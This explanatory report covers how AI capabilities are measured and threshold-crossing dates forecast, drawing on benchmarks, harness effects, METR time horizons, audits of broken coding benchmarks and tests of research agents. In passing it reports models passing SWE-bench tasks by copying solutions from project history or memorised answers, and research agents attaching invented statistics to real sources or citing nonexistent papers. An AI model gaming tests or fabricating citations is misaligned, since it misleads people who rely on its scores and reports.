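# How researchers assess emerging AI capabilities and estimate when thresholds will be crossed

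## What an assessment of an emerging AI capability has to establish

An assessment of an emerging AI capability is an evidence-based judgement about something that AI systems have begun to do or may do soon, such as finding flaws in software, proving theorems or running experiments without supervision. It has to establish what AI systems can do now, how fast that is changing, who is leading, and when a system will reach a stated level of performance. Test results partly answer the first question. To estimate when a system will reach that level, a forecaster first has to know how well the best systems perform and how quickly they are improving.

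Governments are among the main groups asking for assessments of AI capabilities. Those attending the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park set up a recurring scientific review, and over 30 countries and international organisations now nominate experts to advise on it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), begins with what general-purpose AI can do today and how its capabilities might change. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which a rule made too early may be useless or harmful, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may come after the damage. AI companies face similar decisions before each release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

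Different decisions require different evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, surveyed the field for the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors directed and checked it). They argue that security measures should follow demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, whether or not anyone sells access to it. Labour policy can follow observed effects on jobs and wages, although legislatures need years to prepare programmes. They also suggest triggers for rethinking plans that assume slow progress, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own.

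Public rankings are an incomplete guide to who is ahead, because a new capability usually exists first inside the company that developed it, and outside testers cannot cover everything that companies release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) warns on its regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 2026 update, the list still lacked measurements for two recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

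### The basic terms

A capability threshold is a stated level of performance, together with a test for whether a system has reached it. One example is "an AI system solves 75% of the problems in this mathematics test." A phrase like "AI reaches human level" becomes a threshold only once someone supplies a test for it.

Many such tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU, a 2020 exam covering 57 subjects. The state of the art on a benchmark is the best result anyone has shown on it under stated conditions by a stated date. On 20 February 2026, for example, Sarma and colleagues recorded roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and roughly 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to resist memorisation. Gemini's score was the higher of the two on that day, and quoting it later without the date would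 mislead readers.

The rate of progress is the change in a measure per unit of time. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, a gain of about 14 percentage points a year. MMLU then showed saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. After GPT-4, many leading models scored in the high 80s, within a few points of each other and close to the human expert level of about 90%. Extrapolating the earlier gain of 14 points a year would have predicted a score above 100% by 2024.

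Scores also depend on the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Changing the scaffold can raise a score even when the model stays the same. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable one before the real test begins. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most models in one common scaffold and altered it slightly for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview.

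Chance also affects the result, and a confidence interval shows how large that effect may be. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 30% to about 50%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh tasks of the same kind, 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true rate. With 1,000 tasks and the same 40% score, the interval shrinks to about 37% to 43%. The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were selected, so if a task is flawed or the harness is poor, the success rate the model is capable of can lie well outside it.

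Researchers in this field often use two composite measures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, places many benchmarks on a common scale to give each model a single score.

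### The arithmetic of a crossing date

If a measure rises by about the same amount each year, progress is linear and the time left is the distance to the threshold divided by the rate:

time left = (threshold − current level) / rate

On a hypothetical benchmark with a threshold of 70%, the best system scores 40% in January 2026, and scores have been rising by 15 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 30 points would take two years, so the best score would reach the threshold in January 2028.

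Some measures multiply instead of adding. What stays constant then is the doubling time, the period in which the quantity doubles. After *n* doublings the current level has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *n*, so the number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the threshold and the current level:

time left = doubling time × log2(threshold / current level)

In another invented example, the best system in January 2026 completes 2-hour tasks, the threshold is 32 hours, and task length doubles every six months. Reaching 32 hours takes four doublings, or two years, so the threshold is also crossed in January 2028. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

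| | Test score (linear) | Task length (exponential) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% now, 70% needed, 15 points a year: January 2028 | 2 hours now, 32 hours needed, doubling every 6 months: January 2028 |
| Slower progress | 10 points a year: January 2029 | Doubling every 9 months: January 2029 |
| Higher current level | 46% now: August 2027 | 4 hours now: July 2027 |
| Higher threshold | 85% needed: January 2029 | 64 hours needed: July 2028 |

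An error in the estimate of the current level shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however far away the threshold is. If growth is exponential, a starting value that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by exactly one doubling time. An error in the rate shifts the date more the further away the threshold is. If the doubling time is nine months rather than six, a threshold one doubling away is reached three months later, and a threshold ten doublings away is reached two and a half years later. The accuracy of a forecast therefore depends mostly on careful measurement of today's systems when the threshold is near, and almost entirely on the estimated rate when it is distant.

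Sampling error alone can considerably change a short-range forecast. If the 40% in the linear example came from a test of 100 tasks, its confidence interval would be 30% to 50%, and the estimated time left would range from 16 to 32 months even if the assumed rate were correct.

Published projections use the same arithmetic. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI systems completed half-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and that the task length they could handle at that success rate doubled roughly every seven months. At that pace, task length would reach sixteen hours, or two working days, after five doublings, which take about 35 months. That fits their statement that, if the trend continued, systems could handle tasks lasting several days by 2030.

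### What the formulas take for granted

The division is easy to get right. The date can still be badly wrong, because it depends on assumptions that the symbols leave out.

An assessment has to establish that its measure tracks the capability that matters. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in controlled tests than in practical use. METR's tasks illustrate why. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the results, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that can't be scored automatically. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of automatic. A model that reaches eight hours on METR's scale may therefore still be unable to do a professional's full day of work. Also, once developers aim at a benchmark, their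 scores may rise faster than the skill it was meant to measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

The formulas also assume that the scale stays the same between measurements, but in practice testers revise their methods. METR has replaced its original set of tasks with a larger one, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Since May 2026, its page has carried a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A trend line through old and new values may partly reflect these revisions. Even on an unchanged scale, the last ten points may be much harder to gain than the first ten.

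An assessment also has to establish that the rate of progress will persist until the threshold is crossed. Bengio and colleagues argue that it might not, because the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing, the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, and investors could stop paying if returns are poor. The rate can also increase. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, but noted that the trend may have accelerated since 2024.

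Past data cannot fully determine which curve to use. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits for models released from early 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best. It rejected the logistic curve, which grows quickly and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But METR points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against a later plateau. The resulting uncertainty is greater for more distant thresholds.

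Finally, an assessment has to put the threshold in the right place, because the forecast date depends on it. In the evidence that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, the best systems succeeded half the time on software tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes, roughly a fifth as long. If the achievable task length doubles every seven months, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the crossing by about sixteen months on the same data. The wording of the threshold can move dates much further. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for an even chance of the full automation of labour was 2116.

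### Other ways to reach a date

Neither formula works for a task that AI systems cannot do at all. The exponential formula would divide by zero, and the linear one would give a rate of zero, so the predicted crossing would never come. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level. For other tasks, he prefers to reason from the difficulty of the task, the data available and the resources that a human brain needs. He cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics. Extrapolating from that table would have missed most of what mattered nine years later. His alternative is more speculative. He supposes that the computing needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's could lie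 anywhere across some fifteen orders of magnitude. He expects developers to cover three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of success, and he halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong.

Sarma and colleagues describe several kinds of method for forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series into the future. It starts from observable data but cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Compute-based models estimate how much computing power a human-level system would require and when developers will have it. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, gave a median of about 2050, but it depends on estimates of the brain's computing capacity that differ by orders of magnitude. In expert surveys, researchers give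 dates or probabilities. They know the technology directly, but they have no track record on this question and their answers change with its wording. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from many people and score them when the outcome is known. This works well for precise short-term questions, but a question about AGI needs a checkable criterion, and the one chosen tends to be easier to meet than AGI itself. Scenarios describe several possible futures in detail, often without choosing between them. In the OECD's scenarios for 2030, for instance, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and its analysts consider all four plausible.

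The median dates from these methods have mostly moved earlier. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the survey median for machines better than humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues treat the shared direction as a real signal, even though forecasters and AI companies belong to overlapping social networks and may make the same errors. Sarma and colleagues have much less confidence in any particular year. They rate records of computing power and investment high for robustness and specific predicted dates low, because no forecast of AGI has yet come due and can be checked.

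## Gathering and checking the evidence

An evidence file is a table that lists every result a forecast will use, with enough detail for someone else to check each one. The assessor first searches widely through benchmark leaderboards, developers' release pages, research papers and news reports, then traces each claim to its original source, normally the organisation that ran the test. News reports are useful for finding results but often leave out the test conditions.

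That happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The technology site TNW explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses. Its own launch story had made the same comparison. Anyone who checked the results from the organisation that ran the tests would have found two Astra scores, each labelled with its harness.

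For each result, the file gives the date, the exact model version, the harness, the budget and the scorer, which may be a program, a person or another AI model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows why these entries matter with an equation for a benchmark score. Without its subscripts, the equation is:

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score that testers observe, and θ is the model's underlying ability. The function h, which represents one version of one benchmark, turns ability into a score. The score also depends on p, the prompts and harness; r, the computing resources the model may use during the test; j, the judge; and ε, random error. Costa uses the equation to keep track of what affects a score and doesn't estimate any of these quantities. A difference between two scores shows a difference in ability only if h, p, r and j stayed the same and the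 gap is larger than the error.

The file also needs a column for independence. Two results are independent if a mistake in one gives no reason to expect the same mistake in the other. Ten articles about one laboratory's test count as one result. Results from two laboratories that run the same tasks in their own harnesses are only partly independent, since a faulty task affects both.

### Costa's audit of the public record

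Costa wanted to forecast when AI systems would reach certain milestones, but found that the public data couldn't support the analysis without strong extra assumptions, so he or she audited the data instead. The audit, a single-author preprint, covers evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems. Of these, 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. Costa recorded 144 dated events: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections to a test or discoveries that models had already seen its answers.

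Researchers can forecast a capability by relating it to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and then projecting the compute forward. This requires systems with both a compute estimate and a capability measure, such as a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems in the sample have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a time horizon but only eight have a compute estimate. Only seven of the 62 systems have both. All seven were released before 2026, because no closed model released that year has a compute estimate, so a line fitted to them is weak evidence about the current frontier.

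Including more systems would not necessarily solve this problem. Which systems have compute figures depends on what their developers disclose, and disclosure has changed over time. An analyst who treats the missing figures as random assumes that developers who withhold figures get the same capability from a unit of compute as those who disclose them.

The events in the record are also less independent than their number suggests. Of the 71 that carry a substantive measurement, 52 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Those 52 probably include both the 50% and the 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which METR derives from the same test runs. Costa measures the concentration by squaring each source's share of the 71 events and adding the squares, which gives 0.542. Dividing one by that number gives 1.85, so the record is about as concentrated as one with two equally large sources, although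 it draws on 16. If METR's tasks favour some kinds of model, most of the record shares that bias. Only six of the 71 events come from peer-reviewed publications.

These percentages describe only Costa's selection, not all AI systems. Someone who looked for other kinds of test would find METR less dominant. Developers' private records may be much fuller, but outside forecasters can't use them.

### Joining old and new versions of a test

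Testers revise their benchmarks, so a long series often combines scores from different versions. To find out whether forecasters can safely join them, Costa took systems with scores on both versions and fitted a straight line:

g(new score) = α + β × g(old score) + error

The function g puts the scores on a chosen scale, such as a logarithmic one. If the slope β is 1, moving to the new version shifts every system by the same amount on that scale, and the trend is just as steep as before. With any other slope, the new version stretches or compresses the differences between systems.

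METR measured seven of the systems with both Time Horizon 1.0 and Time Horizon 1.1. The slope of the new horizons against the old, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. One doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a horizon that doubled every seven months on the old version would appear to double every 5.8 months on the new version, even with the same models. The ends of the interval give 6.9 and 5.0 months, so the effect could be negligible or large. The slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system was left out. But the method treats the old horizons as exact, although they are also estimates.

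Costa also compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976. A slope of 1 would mean they differed only by a constant. The slope was 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale, so whether the two tests seem to share a scale depends on how the analyst chooses beforehand to express the scores. Costa treats the comparison as a stress test because MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning.

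With so few systems, this method can easily miss a real difference. Its statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if there is one, reaches 80% in both comparisons only when the slope differs from 1 by about 25%. For differences as large as those Costa observed, the power was 63% in the METR comparison and 6% in the MMLU comparison, so the MMLU slope of 0.976 is little evidence that the tests share a scale. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems for METR's versions and 23 for the MMLU pair, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

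Costa proposes that testers re-run a planned set of older models, spread over the whole range of scores, whenever they change a benchmark. Until they do, forecasters are safer keeping each version's scores in a separate series.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can change a model's score on the same tasks. The benchmark consists of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

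The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which carry over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

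| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

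Astra performed better and cost less in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect about five weeks earlier. Its engineers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games and saw that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This result calls for caution because OpenAI ran the experiment itself and benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra were consistent with its result.

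Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still a very large gain between two models released within months of each other. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% figure and describes the benchmark as saturated.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A rate of progress should be calculated from a single harness, preferably the Standard one. For a safety decision, the higher score is more relevant, since users will have the developer's features too. A threshold of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" doesn't specify a harness, and on 3 September it had been crossed on one but not the other. A forecaster has to name the harness before the results arrive, or the predicted date can't be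 checked.

### When the tasks are faulty

Many benchmarks, including well-known ones, mark some correct answers as wrong, and a careful record of the protocol doesn't fix this. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so an honest test-taker can't score much above 93%. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two coding benchmarks found far more serious faults.

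SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. Progress later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible.

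OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

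The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so it isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only about three points above the 80.9% that models had already reached. A forecaster who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this limit for a slowdown in AI progress.

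OpenAI also found that memorised answers had raised scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included memorised information from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of some problem descriptions or of the original fixes word for word. The published percentages don't show how much faulty tests lowered the scores or how much memorised answers raised them.

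OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about seven points a month. At that pace, the linear formula would predict a perfect score in less than three months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the rest.

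If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. Models can also pass in other ways without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solution from a project's history of changes.

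OpenAI sells coding models, so an outside check of its audit is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The post is weaker evidence than a documented review with five engineers per task, but it describes the same kinds of fault. Its figure is probably lower than OpenAI's partly because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

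Repeating a test does not provide independent evidence of a capability. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety first reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 to make sure that its own harness worked. This is good practice and rules out one source of error, but both scores depend on the same tasks, including the broken ones, so the evidence file should not count them separately as evidence of coding ability.

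### AI research agents as compilers of evidence

Much of this work now looks suited to AI research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Companies offer them as "deep research" tools. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version that can search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The agent chooses which pages to fetch and adds their text to a pool of evidence. It repeats this until it stops, then writes the report from the pool.

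Larger systems divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines open-source systems in which a searcher condenses the pages it finds, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each step rewrites the previous step's output, and a number can lose its source or its conditions in the process.

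#### Citations

Hirsch and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. They measured citation recall, which is how often the cited sources support a statement that needs a citation. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented statistic to a real source that didn't contain it. These percentages are approximate because an AI model did the scoring, and on a sample of 50 sentences it chose the same error category as human reviewers 76% of the time.

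Errors were least common when an agent worked on one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages that the searcher agent copied from single pages had lost important context, while 70.8% of the researcher agent's sentences contained a mistake. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the researcher agent's notes, citation recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four points, so chance may account for part of the gain.

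Commercial models also have trouble with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents on questions drawn from a set of 130. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring highest.

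Longer searches made this worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, such as searches and page fetches, for two models. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links and relevance hardly changed, so a reader who clicked on a few citations would not notice the decline. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. An AI model again did the scoring, after the researchers had calibrated it on 50 to 100 examples. Developers have since replaced both models with newer ones, which may do better.

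In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 had produced for the same set of questions, and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. They counted a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page, and 3% to 13% of links were invented by this measure. The true share may be lower, because a real page that nobody archived would also count as invented. Of the two deep research agents, Google's had a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a link-checking tool, dead links fell below 1%, though a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim.

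#### Omissions

A report can also be accurate but leave out the most important result. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has 144 research tasks built from networks of linked Wikipedia articles, and 44,102 points that a report might cover. The agents saw only the question. The score combines breadth across subtopics with depth within them, and a partly covered point earns nothing. Claude Opus 5 came first among 16 agents with 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 50.98%. Each task has about 300 points, and a sensible author would leave some out, so Claude Opus 5's missing 43% is not all error. The test is more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how much a report has missed.

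Medical researchers have a stricter standard, because a systematic review is supposed to find every relevant study. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, experts had already identified 18 articles for a review. The best of six AI models found 13 of them and added one that doesn't exist. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* tested six tools, and the share of invented articles ranged from zero to more than 80%. Different researchers who gave a tool the same prompt also got different articles, so others could not have reproduced the search. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, which covered dental implants, ChatGPT gave reasons for excluding papers that don't exist. These were small tests, and some used ordinary chat tools instead of research agents.

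#### Stale and partial pages

For figures that change every month, an agent also has to read the current version of a page. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI search services do this. Between September and November 2026, they put pages with secret codes on their own servers and asked the services about them. A correct code in the answer proved that the service had read the page, and the researchers checked the server's log to see whether it had fetched a new copy. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services all reused stored copies, so answers could reflect an outdated page for 30 minutes to a day or more. A service that failed to open a page could also keep treating it as unavailable after the page was working again.

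The services also missed parts of pages without notifying the user. None of them read content that appears only when a browser runs JavaScript, and xAI read only the first half megabyte of a page. If a leaderboard loads its table with JavaScript, an agent that relies on these services may miss the table and take a figure from an old news story.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of using data that is too recent. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, agents sometimes used current data to answer questions with a cutoff date in the past. This would spoil a backtest, which may use only what forecasters could have known at the time.

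#### What a person still has to check

The results on single documents suggest having an agent look for pages and copy out the exact passages, in many short searches instead of one long one, and having a person combine the passages.

A person should find every number used to calculate a date in its source and compare the model version, harness and test date there with the entry in the file. Automatic checks would not have caught the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because both numbers are real and have working links. The mistake appears only when someone compares the two harness entries. For leaderboards, the person should use an ordinary browser and save a dated copy.

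The remaining citations can be checked by sampling. If 30 randomly chosen citations contain no errors, the error rate in the whole report is below 10%, with 95% confidence. Rejecting a bad report takes less work, because a few unsupported claims among the first ten are reason enough to redo it.

Sampling the agent's list can't show which systems or tests are missing, so the assessor needs to compare it with a list from another source, such as a benchmark's own leaderboard. Costa kept a separate record of four systems that the audit had left out, so that readers could see the gap. The assessor should also search for each benchmark by name together with words like "audit", "correction" and "retracted", because earlier advice may be out of date. For example, an agent that read only OpenAI's February 2026 article would still recommend SWE-bench Pro.

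## How well past rates of progress predicted other technologies

AI's history is too short to test thoroughly whether rates of progress last, but many older technologies have decades of cost records. Researchers can hide the later part of such a record, extrapolate from the earlier part, and compare the forecast with what happened. This kind of backtest is also called hindcasting.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

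Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In technology forecasting, "Moore's law" now also means the general claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = initial cost × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and it is negative when the technology gets cheaper.

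Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It relates cost to cumulative production, the total amount ever made, instead of time:

cost = constant × (cumulative production)^ω

The exponent ω in Wright's law is also negative, so cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If production stopped, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict that cost keeps falling.

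*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast badly, a sign of overfitting. Among the other formulas, errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

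Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about 23% (ω = −0.38). Cumulative production doubled roughly every 2.2 years, so the cost fell by about 11% a year. Fitting Moore's law directly gives the same rate. Across 51 technologies, Wright's law did only slightly better, even though the test used the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

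In AI, the closest counterpart to cumulative production is probably the computing power developers use for training. While that computing power grows steadily, forecasts based on time and forecasts based on compute will be similar. If investors cut back, a forecast based only on time could miss the slowdown. The historical data can't show which kind of forecast would be more accurate in that case, because Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth.

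### A backtest of 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors in Moore's law forecasts are and whether forecasters can know their size in advance. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For the other 53, they went through each record year by year, estimated the rate of progress from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year of the record. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

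Farmer and Lafond found that the errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate their formula predicted. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts showed no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism. At longer horizons, actual progress was somewhat slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

When they estimated the rate from more years of data, the errors kept shrinking up to 16 years, the longest period in their main comparison. One would expect this if each technology's underlying rate stayed roughly constant. It suggests that a few recent points that look faster are not enough reason for a forecaster to discard old data.

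Even a reliable trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grew from a factor of two for 2020 to a factor of more than five for 2030.

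### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then each year:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the steady part of the change, and the shock n is the random part, with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks accumulate, so a year of slow progress leaves the technology permanently behind its old path, whereas in an ordinary trend line with random scatter, a bad year has no effect on later ones. The same equation can describe a growing capability if y is the capability's base-2 logarithm, so that an increase of one in y means one doubling.

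The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, and then adds τ years of progress at that rate to the current value. The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast:

error = τ × (μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

If the shocks are independent, the average of m of them has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the error in the rate by τ multiplies its variance by τ², so the first part of the error has a variance of K²τ²/m. The second part is a sum of τ shocks and has a variance of K²τ. The two parts depend on shocks from different years, so their variances add:

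error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term represents future shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate exactly. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the rate from a limited record. The terms are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon τ is longer than the record m, uncertainty about the rate adds more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

The shocks in real cost data are often correlated, with fast years tending to follow fast years. Farmer and Lafond represent this by letting a fraction θ of each year's new shock carry over into the next year. Correlated shocks cancel out less, both in the past data that supply the rate and in the future. With a long record and a distant horizon, the error variance is multiplied by approximately:

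(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

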